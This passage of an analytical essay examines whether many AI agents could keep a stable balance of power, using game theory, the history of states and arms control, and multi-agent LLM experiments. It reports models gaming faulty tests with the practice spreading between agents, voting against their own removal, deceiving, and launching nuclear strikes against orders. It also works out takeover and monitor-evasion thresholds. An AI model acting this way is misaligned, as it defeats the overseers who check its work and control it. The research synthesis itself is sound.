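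The power to make binding commitments can also do harm. Hammond and colleagues list threats, extortion and mistaken commitments among the risks, and limits on commitment power among the possible remedies. An agent that can prove it will never take more than 0.65 can also prove that it will fight unless it gets 0.69. If both sides commit to incompatible demands before either has read the other's code, they will fight a war that neither can call off.

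A rising agent may be more convincing if it gives up hardware than if it makes a promise, because others could count its processors instead of trusting its future intentions. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to transfer or limit the sources of its new strength. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too. A rising agent could hand over enough processors to hold its chance of victory at 0.67 instead of 0.9. By the earlier calculation, peace would then be worth about 3.07 to the declining agent, just enough to make an attack unprofitable.

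This works less well when one transfer changes the balance a lot. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns thought he would use the advantage to demand more. Fearon found that this kind of problem leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer produces a large jump in military strength. Processors come in small units, so agents could exchange them gradually and check the effect. But a much better algorithm is harder to divide, and an agent that has shared one can't take it back.

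### Monitoring as a repeated game

Even a steady balance may cost too much to maintain. Powell describes a separate reason for war, in which a state prefers to fight now rather than pay for deterrence forever. Suppose two equally strong agents share an income of 1 per period and each has to spend 0.15 on defence, leaving each with 0.35. If a war would destroy a fifth of the income but leave the winner with the rest and no need for defence, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer war. If they could replace most of their defences with mutual monitoring at a cost of 0.05 each, they would keep 0.45 and prefer peace.

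Monitoring can replace defence only if it makes cheating unprofitable. The standard model of this is a repeated game, in which the same agents face the same choice each period. Let *v* be how much more an agent gets from peace than from conflict in each period. The agent can cheat for a one-time gain of *g*, for example by secretly taking others' computing power. The others detect this with probability *q*, and if they do, they permanently stop cooperating with it from the next period on.

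Peace in every later period is worth δ*v*/(1 − δ) today. A cheat loses that amount with probability *q*, so keeping the peace pays if

*g* ≤ δ*qv*/(1 − δ)

If *v* is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the chance of detection is one half, the right side is 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 / 0.1 = 4.5. An agent would then stay honest if it could gain 3 by cheating, but not if it could gain 5. To deter cheating for a gain of 3, the monitors need to detect only one cheat in three, because each agent has a long future to lose. The threat of losing that future is a much better foundation for mutual monitoring than good faith, since it works even for agents that would lie whenever lying benefited them.

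The formula also gives a reason for the fast detection that the designers of the AI immune system want. Early detection reduces the cheat's gain, even if it doesn't make the punishment much worse. If an agent could steal 5 over a whole period and the monitors stopped it after a tenth of that time, it would gain only 0.5, far below the limit of 4.5.

False alarms weaken deterrence. Suppose the monitors also wrongly accuse an honest agent in 5 per cent of periods, and the punishment is still permanent. Peace then lasts 20 periods on average before a false alarm ends it. An honest agent expects less benefit from future peace, and honesty protects it less from punishment, so the largest gain from cheating that monitoring can deter falls from 4.5 to about 2.8.

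A shorter punishment would do less harm to agents punished by mistake, but the monitors would have to detect more cheats to achieve the same deterrence. If the others suspended a cheat for ten periods and then readmitted it, and there were no false alarms, the limit would be about 2.9. Yamakawa's temporary shutdowns are closer to this arrangement than to permanent exclusion.

Other agents also have to carry out the punishment. If suspending a cheat means losing a useful trading partner, each agent would prefer that the others do it. An agent that expects its neighbours not to punish it has little to fear from being caught. A society could punish agents that fail to punish cheats, but its monitors would then have to detect those failures as well as theft.

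### When a cheat could win everything

The calculation so far assumes that the other agents can still act after one agent cheats. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Repetition can't deter either of them from shooting, however much they value the future, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

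The same is true of an agent that tries to take total control. Suppose ten equal agents each get 1 per period in peace, and one of them can attempt a takeover that succeeds with probability *s*. If the takeover succeeds, the agent gets all ten shares in every later period, and if it fails, the agent gets nothing. The agent expects to gain from the attempt if 10*s* is greater than 1, so the others have to stop more than 90 per cent of attempts to deter it. The discount factor doesn't affect this threshold, because the reward for success lasts as long as the punishment for failure, so patience doesn't deter a takeover as it deters theft.

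With a thousand equal agents, a successful takeover wins a thousand times an agent's own share, so it is worth trying if the chance of success is better than one in a thousand. Spreading power over more agents should make each of them less likely to succeed, but it also makes success more valuable to each. Whether the society becomes safer depends on which effect is larger.

Mild punishment makes the problem worse. If the ten agents only suspended a failed usurper, so that it kept half the value of its future, an attempt would be worthwhile at about a 5 per cent chance of success instead of 10. Detecting such an attempt is useless unless the monitors can also stop it in time, because a successful takeover would leave nobody to impose the punishment.

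Mutual monitoring therefore depends on no agent being able to dominate. It can deter an agent from stealing a rival's processors only while the others are strong enough to punish it. Fearon's reasoning suggests that an agent restrained for growing too fast, before it had done anything wrong, might fight unless the others could credibly promise it a better future under the limits than it could expect from a war.

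## What the history of states shows

States have lived without a common ruler for thousands of years, so researchers can check whether a state nearing dominance usually meets the resistance Waltz expected. They can also check whether arms inspectors and peacekeepers have helped.

### How often one state came to dominate

Most of what scholars believed about the balance of power came from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History*, a 2007 article by the political scientist William Wohlforth and eight co-authors, examined state systems outside modern Europe. Their case studies also appeared as a book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). They cover the ancient Middle East during the rise of Assyria, the Greek city-states and Persia, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from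 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900, with two more on Rome.

The group asked whether each system stayed balanced, with at least two leading powers, and whether threatened states tried to keep it that way. They counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to check the state that might dominate the whole system. A state could do this by finding allies, building up its own strength or copying the leader's methods. Joining the rising power to gain an advantage over a local rival did not count, even if it was sensible policy. The group classed a system as mainly hierarchical if one state came to dominate most of it politically and militarily.

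Kaufman and colleagues report that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon, 2009) reviews four books on the subject and also concludes that balance is not the normal condition of international relations.

The group considered several reasons why balancing fails. Stopping a rising power benefits every state it threatens, so each would rather let the others do it. States also find it hard to tell which power is the real danger. Around 200 BCE, Rhodes and Pergamon asked Rome for help against nearby Macedon. Rome helped, and went on to rule all three. If AI agents united against the most powerful one, they could similarly hand control to the second most powerful.

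Rising powers also work to keep their opponents from uniting. Victoria Hui, who wrote the chapter on ancient China, stresses that they can offer some states a share of the gains and bribe officials in others. The state of Qin did both, and by 221 BCE it had conquered all its main rivals. Weaker states could try to catch up by copying the leader's reforms, but powerful people inside them often resisted because they stood to lose.

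The hegemons in these studies had far less control than a singleton would. Even Rome had neighbours it didn't control, including the Parthian Empire, and Ming China's supremacy over Korea and Vietnam was looser than direct rule. So the cases show that a balance of power often breaks down, but not that one ruler then controls everything. However, an AI agent might be able to reach the whole world, which no ancient empire could do.

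### What defenders of the theory have kept

Defenders have mostly made narrower claims. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) examined five centuries of alliances and found that coalitions often formed against a potential hegemon in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. When power at sea was more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and states allied with the leader more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. An AI agent that grew by selling useful services would resemble a sea power more than Napoleon's France, so other agents might well join it.

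Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, defend the theory in another way. They found that over the past two centuries, great powers typically avoided balancing through alliances but consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances. If AI agents did the same, several might stay independent, but they would be in an arms race. A small agent that needed allies would be in danger, because the stronger agents would rarely form alliances.

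In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, Nexon thinks a weak version of the theory might survive. It would keep Waltz's account of the pressures on states but drop his prediction that these pressures produce a balance. That version gives little reason to hope that a society of AI agents will stay multipolar without institutions to keep it so.

### Whether the number of powers predicts war

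Kaufman and colleagues tested whether balances of power last, not whether they bring peace. Deutsch and Singer's 1964 case for having many powers was theoretical, but Singer tested a related idea in a 1972 study with Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey. They measured how concentrated power was among the major states from 1820 to 1965 and compared this with the amount of war. A more even distribution of power was associated with less war in the nineteenth century but more war in the twentieth.

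The 1972 study measured how concentrated power was, which is different from the number of powers, since three powers may be equal or very unequal. Scholars who study pairs of states also disagree. Some expect peace when the two states are equally strong, while power transition theorists expect it when one is clearly stronger.

Waltz (2000) still held that competition among many powers is more complicated than competition between two. A single leading power doesn't guarantee peace either. Monteiro argues in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that the strategy the United States needs to preserve its military lead will cause it to fight frequent wars.

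The evidence is also thin, because there are few separate historical systems to compare. Motin (2024) studied systems with three great powers and developed three little-discussed cases, one from the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BCE and two from China in the third and sixth centuries CE. Scholars disagree on how to count great powers. Motin counts three today (China, Russia and the United States), but others would count two or one.

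The results are too inconsistent to yield a rule. Doya and colleagues therefore can't use history to identify a safe number of AI agents, nor can their critics use it to show that many agents are more dangerous than two.

### Why states refuse inspection

Rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons, even when doing so would save both of them money. A state could remove its rival's fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors in, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections are the main obstacle, because they can reveal how to defeat the state that accepts them.

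In their model, inspection must be thorough enough to deter cheating. With the notation slightly simplified, this requires

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save through a deal, G is what the cheating side gains from the new weapons, k is the cost of the effort, and δ is the discount factor. Inspection must also reveal little enough that the inspecting side would rather keep the deal than use what it has learned.

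If δ is 0.9, λ (the cheat's chance of success per period) is 0.1, S is 1, G is 3 and k is 0.05, the inspectors need to detect at least 16 per cent of unfinished efforts each period. Doubling λ to 0.2, with nothing else changed, raises that minimum to 43 per cent. If any inspection able to detect more than 30 per cent would also show the inspecting side how to win a war, the two sides can make a deal in the first case but not in the second.

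Coe and Vaynman show that without this danger, the two sides could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Perfect inspection would leave neither side weaker than it would be with no deal, and both would save the cost of arming.

Their clearest historical case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington could have led to his death, and his refusal to allow them helped bring about the 2003 invasion.

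Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build and was almost impossible to hide, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. A factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so checking limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they might have revealed how little war material it had.

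The United States and the Soviet Union found a way round the problem in the 1980s, when they agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. They later devised a sensor for one missile factory that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the others.

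Coe and Vaynman chose these cases because they varied widely, and the arms races in them account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. This is good evidence that the problem is common, although other obstacles may have contributed to the failures.

AI agents would probably face the same problem. Coe and Vaynman note that warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. An AI agent might use the same processors to plan both farm deliveries and attacks, so anyone who inspected them for attack plans would see everything else too. Better sensors won't necessarily help, because the information that proves compliance can also give the other side a military advantage (*Better Monitoring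 and Better Spying*, 2021).

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that some arms-control agreements rest partly on each side accepting that the other can hurt it. A race for AI may lack this basis for restraint if the winner might gain a lasting monopoly. Takahashi's condition therefore matters for inspection as well as for punishment.

### Whether peacekeepers make peace last

The UN doesn't send peacekeepers to countries at random. If it sends them to the hardest cases, they will look less effective than they are. Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, therefore first studied where peacekeepers go after civil wars, then tried to control for factors that affect both where they go and how hard it is to keep the peace there. The study found that peacekeepers make an important contribution to keeping the peace.

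According to GSDRC's summary of Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, peacekeepers went in after 41 of the 115 civil wars she examined, and their presence reduced the risk of another war by more than 55 per cent. Traditional missions reduced the risk by about 86 per cent, observer missions by 81 per cent, and enforcement missions by just under half. Only one of the estimates for individual mission types was statistically significant, so the ranking is uncertain. Enforcement missions may also have had harder jobs, since they can be sent without the warring parties' consent.

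In *Interstate Peacekeeping*, Fortna found that peacekeepers also help with wars between states, which are a closer parallel to conflict among independent agents. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016) argue that the results after civil wars also depend on the number and type of peacekeepers.

DFID's *Analysis of Post Conflict Stabilization*, a study for Britain's development ministry, found that negotiated settlements of civil wars were more likely to break down than military victories. This finding is less encouraging for the Japanese proposals, which depend on negotiated settlements.

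Fortna's results suggest that a third party can help without being able to overpower anyone, which gives some support to Yamakawa's arbiters and monitors but less to an immune system that could isolate any agent in the world. Peacekeepers usually come from countries outside the conflict, but a worldwide society of AI agents would have no outsiders except people, who may be too slow to help.

### Where AI agents differ from states

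Conquest would probably benefit an AI agent more than it did most empires. A state that takes a province has to govern people who may rebel, and better methods of administration have let empires grow larger. An agent that seizes a data centre could run copies of itself there almost at once, and the processors could not rebel. This makes domination easier, and of the differences between AI agents and states, it has the most predictable effect.

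Copying could also help the weaker agents. If they obtained the leader's program, they could match the leader almost immediately, without the internal resistance that delays reform in states. Great powers balance mainly by arming and imitating, and AI agents might be better than states at this kind of balancing. Whether copying favours the leader or its rivals overall depends on how well the leader can guard its program, which we can't determine from the history of states.

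Fast agents could form a coalition in seconds, but slow communication was only part of what held human coalitions back. Each member also wanted the others to do the fighting, and fast agents could want the same. Speed would probably make inspection harder, because an agent might write a new software weapon in hours, whereas a battleship took years to build. Chip factories and power stations still take a long time to build, so the naval treaties are a fairly good precedent for limiting those, but a poor one for limiting software.

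The lack of natural borders is harder to judge. Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography. The sea helped protect Greece from Persia, but the Romans used the Mediterranean as a transport route. On a computer network, every agent is in effect a neighbour of every other. This might strengthen balancing, since distant states are the most tempted to leave balancing to others, but it also removes the barriers that can protect a weak state.

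A worldwide society of AI agents would also have no outside powers that could join it. Europe kept its balance of power partly because new powers, notably Russia and the United States, joined from its edges. Among AI agents, somebody would have to build any new powers, and a dominant agent could try to prevent this. The lack of outside powers therefore probably favours domination, though this effect is less certain than that of easy conquest.

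Software that AI agents can inspect gives them their best chance of doing better than states. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector who would see everything but report only whether a state was complying. States have trouble trusting such an inspector, who may be biased or secretly working for the enemy. Two AI agents could instead write an inspection program together and run it on a sealed machine. The program would answer yes or no, and the agents would then delete it and all the data it had examined. If this worked, it would remove the conflict between transparency and security.

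A leak would be worse than in a human inspection, though, because a spy who copied an agent's program would have a working copy of the agent rather than just a battle plan. The inspection program would also have to recognise a forbidden plan in an agent that may be more capable than it is. It is fairly likely that software can make inspections reveal less, but much less certain that passing one would be evidence that an agent has no forbidden plan.

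## Experiments and experience with groups of AI agents

Researchers can rerun a crisis between AI agents hundreds of times with one condition changed, which historians can't do with crises between states. Newer models have replaced many of the agents studied so far, but the experiments still show how agents treat one another when nothing guarantees good faith.

### Survival as an unprogrammed goal

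The Cyber Rodent colony, an early Japanese example, evolved rewards for finding batteries and exchanging programs. Doya and colleagues count autonomy among three areas where AI still has much to learn from the brain, because engineers choose an AI agent's goals, while animals choose their own. The Cyber Rodents' engineers let the rewards evolve but set the rules of selection, under which a colony that ignored batteries couldn't have lasted. The robots are therefore good evidence that selection can produce a survival goal nobody programmed, but weak evidence about agents that have never faced such selection.

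Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents running on eight language models, which learn from human writing, in a simulated world of 30 by 30 squares. Each turn, an agent uses one unit of energy to stay still or two to move. It gains 50 units on a square with food and dies if it runs out of energy. Agents can send messages, give energy away, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami explained these rules to the agents but did not tell them to survive.

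When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced and their numbers grew exponentially. In a longer experiment with room for only 60 agents, GPT-4o agents often shared energy and occasionally attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini agents shared little and did not attack. In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food available. The table gives the proportion of trials in which an agent attacked or shared energy, and how often agents obeyed an order to fetch treasure when they had to cross deadly poison to reach it.

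| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed the deadly order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

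All these percentages are multiples of a sixth, which suggests that each setting had only six trials, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six. An attacker gained very little, since the victim's energy would keep it alive for about 20 more turns at most. The instructions listed killing among the possible actions, which may have suggested the idea.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models learn survival habits from human writing and that larger models are more aggressive. The first conclusion is plausible, but the table gives little support for the second, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. A general drive to survive should also have appeared in both tests, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attacked in half the trials, always walked into the poison when ordered to. Adding one sentence that told agents they were players in a simulation game nearly stopped GPT-4o's attacks. These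 agents seem to have had no fixed instinct, and their behaviour depended heavily on how they understood the situation.

### Three ways for a group to fail

Killing a neighbour for its energy is only one way a group of agents can fail. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate between agents with the same goal, and conflict is the same failure between agents with different goals. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example when sellers' agents agree to keep prices high. A remedy for one failure can worsen another. For example, a private channel between two agents might prevent a misunderstanding, but it would also help them fix prices.

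Yamakawa's agents on their distant planet don't fit neatly into this scheme. They share a goal, so a fight between two of their teams would count as miscoordination. But the teams would be fighting because their local values differ, and to them it would look like any other conflict. Experiments with agents that start with different goals are therefore relevant to his society too, though they are a harsher test than he had in mind.

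### Conflict

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) tested eight agents that led invented nations for 14 simulated days. In each run, all eight used the same model and could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation, and ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02 in the scenario that began without a conflict. Military capacity grew with every model in every scenario, although the agents could disarm.

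GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear strike, and such strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of actions or less for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They made up about 7 per cent for a version of GPT-4 without safety training, and one of its explanations was "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues gave some nations conflicting aims and called their work a proof of concept. It shows that such agents can escalate without provocation, but not how often they would do so in other settings.

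Simple changes to agents' settings and instructions can greatly reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral scenario with a small model that had little safety training. Reducing the randomness of its answers almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking each agent to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. This is encouraging for someone who owns all the agents and can give them the same instructions, but rival owners would have to trust each other to do so. Stronger reasoning did not reduce the danger in simulations by Xu and colleagues, described in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), in which models used deception and even launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's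 orders.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously announced what they intended to do and chose what they would actually do. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and random accidents built into the simulation twice escalated a lesser strike by GPT-5.2 to that level. Even when losing badly, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

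GPT-5.2's behaviour changed sharply when a game had a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent. In one game it held back for 18 turns and struck on the last, just after its opponent, Gemini, had noted its habit of threatening more than it did. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate their effect from that of other details in the scenarios. Still, the pattern resembles Powell's declining state, which fights because waiting would be worse. It is also a problem for any monitor that judges agents by their record, because a long record of restraint was a poor guide to what GPT-5.2 would do once it was about to lose.

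A much simpler experiment isolates the effects of the number of agents, time and communication. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) let agents choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing, and ended the game at the first attack. An agent did best by attacking alone and worst by being the only one not to attack, and peace was better for everyone than a mutual attack. Four models played 320 games in all.

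| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents that know there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents that can send public messages | 42.5% |

In the second row, most of the increase in attacks from two agents to three may come from having one more agent that might attack, so it is weak evidence for Waltz and Mearsheimer's view that two great powers are safer than many. If each agent independently attacked with a probability of about 41 per cent, there would be an attack in 65 per cent of games with two agents and 79 per cent of games with three. This comparison is rough, because the models differed widely in how often they attacked. The first attack also ended the game, so the third agent could never join the victim against the attacker. The experiment therefore leaves out the main reason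 for thinking that several powers might restrain one another.

The third row fits the theory of repeated games. In the last period, neither agent risks losing future peace by attacking, so both should attack. Since that attack will come anyway, neither has a reason to hold back in the period before, and so on back to the first. An AI agent that knew when its owner would replace it might reason the same way. Public messages helped even though they were not binding. Fearon's proof that talk changes nothing applies to a side making a final demand. These agents were instead deciding whether to risk trusting each other, and a promise can help with that.

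Some of the variation in agents' behaviour comes from the situation and some appears to be chance. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend decisions in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in between 8 and 23 per cent of answers. A model asked the same crisis question five times gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more after a prompt that primed them for coercion, and a framing that stressed norms strongly reduced escalation. The models in the benchmark answered single questions and never met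 an opponent, but their inconsistency is a problem for a society of agents too, because an agent that inspected another's plans could not be sure that the other would later make the same decision in the same situation.

### Sharing a limited resource

Agents can also ruin one another without attacking. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation that tests whether agents can manage a common resource. In one of its three scenarios, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they catch as much as they like and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If the agents take a total of 50 tons from a full lake, it refills, but if they take 60, it holds only 80 tons the next month. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently.

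Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs, and most models never did. Allowing the agents to talk reduced overuse by 21 per cent. Warning them that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a stated amount also helped. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording of this hint. If the hint helps an agent, the agent's problem was poor prediction rather than a lack of goodwill, and a superintelligent agent shouldn't need it.

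Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer, instructed to maximise its own profit, to a group of four agents that had learned to cooperate. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, and the total catch nearly halved. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less, but they had no means of forcing it to.

Rehm (2026) ran a fishing simulation in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* in which five agents could make their own laws. After each catch, they could write laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them. The simulation then carried out any law that a majority passed. These laws could impose fines, catch limits and transfers, or even remove a member. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round, and one that could not cover a shortfall from its savings dropped out permanently. Rehm ran eight newer models five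 times each in every condition.

When fish were plentiful, 75 per cent of groups with laws lasted all 12 rounds with no agent starving, compared with 52.5 per cent of groups without laws. This difference was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for making six comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents, and 2.5 per cent of groups with laws succeeded, compared with none of the groups without them.

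The groups usually failed at the vote. Agents often proposed removing a member, which would have left enough for the rest. But when the test showed voters which member would be removed, they passed only 1.6 per cent of such laws. Rehm then put one removal law to voters in several versions. It won 8 per cent of votes when the member to be removed was identified at once and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Self-interest was part of the reason. One model voted for its own bills 85 per cent of the time when they turned out to remove another agent, but 3 per cent when they removed the agent that wrote them.

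These votes bear on Yamakawa's idea that agents would accept being paused because they could be restarted. In another set of ballots, a note that the removed agent would leave unharmed hardly changed the result. One sentence appealing to an agent's duty or self-interest could have a large effect, and agreement to one's own removal ranged from 2.5 to 91 per cent depending on the wording. A society that wanted the power to suspend its members would do better to pass general rules before anyone knew whom they would affect. It would also need to guard against agents that won votes through clever wording.

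When one agent had the power to enact laws alone, only 15 per cent of groups succeeded. When groups started with a shared reserve of 100 units, 27.5 per cent did. The reserve reduced the number of agents that had to lose, which no voting procedure could do. In principle it was large enough to save everyone, because the lake fell short by at most seven units a round, or 84 over the whole game, yet all five agents survived in only ten of 40 runs. Extra time to reason raised the success rate by as much as the reserve did, but those groups succeeded by removing members.

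### When cheating spreads

A society that relies on its members to keep order needs them to stay honest when other members do not. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The rules forbade tricking the tests and required any agent that couldn't finish to stop and explain why. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it. Vaid fixed the design of 17 experiments in advance and ran them with 20,111 agents on six leading models. Each agent was one working session of a model, and about 80 per cent of the sessions used GPT-5.6 Luna.

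Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, which labelled anything that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but when the instructions also said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, a third of team members cheated in the first round, before they had anything to copy.

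Catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid offers two explanations, that an accepted cheat works as permission and that it supplies a method. Rejection removes the permission but leaves the method visible. Cheating could also carry over to new work. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32 per cent of the others. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

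Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated every time. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after it started to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule, so the spread depends a great deal on the task.

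These numbers are worrying for a society whose members police one another. Mutual monitoring works best if monitors fail independently. Suppose five monitors decide by majority, and take Vaid's figures as the chance that each of them has gone bad. A majority goes bad about once in 13,000 cases at 2 per cent, but in about 39 per cent of cases at 44 per cent, even if the five are otherwise independent. The true figures for monitors could be much lower, because monitoring is a different job from programming, but monitors also see more misconduct than anyone else and so would have the most to copy.

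One of Yamakawa's arbiters could do similar damage by wrongly approving a harmful sub-goal, because other agents might take the ruling as permission. The AI immune system could also spread harmful behaviour, because it would send descriptions of new threats around the world, and a description detailed enough to help agents recognise a trick may also teach them how to do it. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading.

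Honest neighbours did help when they spoke up early. In the networks, warnings held the share of cheats after three rounds to 12 per cent, instead of 30 per cent. In teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82 per cent did if the record had already accepted the cheat. This is a good argument for detecting cheating quickly and letting monitors speak before any official decision. But speaking up may not be enough. Vaid mentions a group of research agents that reported a cheat to the others but had no tools to stop it from spreading.

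Agents also differed in how well they resisted cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If all monitors came from the most resistant model, however, they would share its other blind spots. The ranking may also not hold in other settings. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models to cheat, and these models passed the habit to stronger ones through code and shared memory. According to Vaid, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in that study. Code review reduced the number of cheats that got through, but reviewing agents also rejected some genuine solutions.

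Such cheating is closer to what Hammond and colleagues call a network effect, in which a small change in a few agents greatly changes the behaviour of the whole group. It isn't quite collusion in their sense, because the agents made no agreement and had no competition to suppress. A monitor looking for secret deals could therefore miss it.

### Large teams with one owner

Very large groups of agents have also worked together successfully. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents spent 88 hours finding OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes a smaller project in which dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

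These teams lend some support to Yamakawa's view that a common goal can hold many agents together. The Navier–Stokes result suggests that agents can divide up a hard problem without each one comparing all its sub-goals with every other agent's.

But the teams had advantages that a society of rivals would lack. Each had a single owner, who could stop any agent and decide what resources it got, and no agent could keep what it gained at another's expense. Mathematics also has an unusually good arbiter in proof-checking software, which checks each step impartially and which agents can't persuade to accept an invalid one. An agent therefore gains nothing from a false proof, whereas Vaid's faulty test rewarded exactly the agents that broke the rules. Yamakawa's arbiters would have to judge which of two useful projects matters more, and checking a proof can't settle that.

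In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Google researchers Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect future AI to be a society rather than a single mind. They point out that even one reasoning model works through something like a debate between several points of view, and that strengthening this debate makes its answers more accurate. They propose that people put as much effort into building institutions for agents as into building the agents. Their example is a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. They also propose, much as Doya and colleagues do, that AI systems in different branches of government check one another and the AI systems of private companies.

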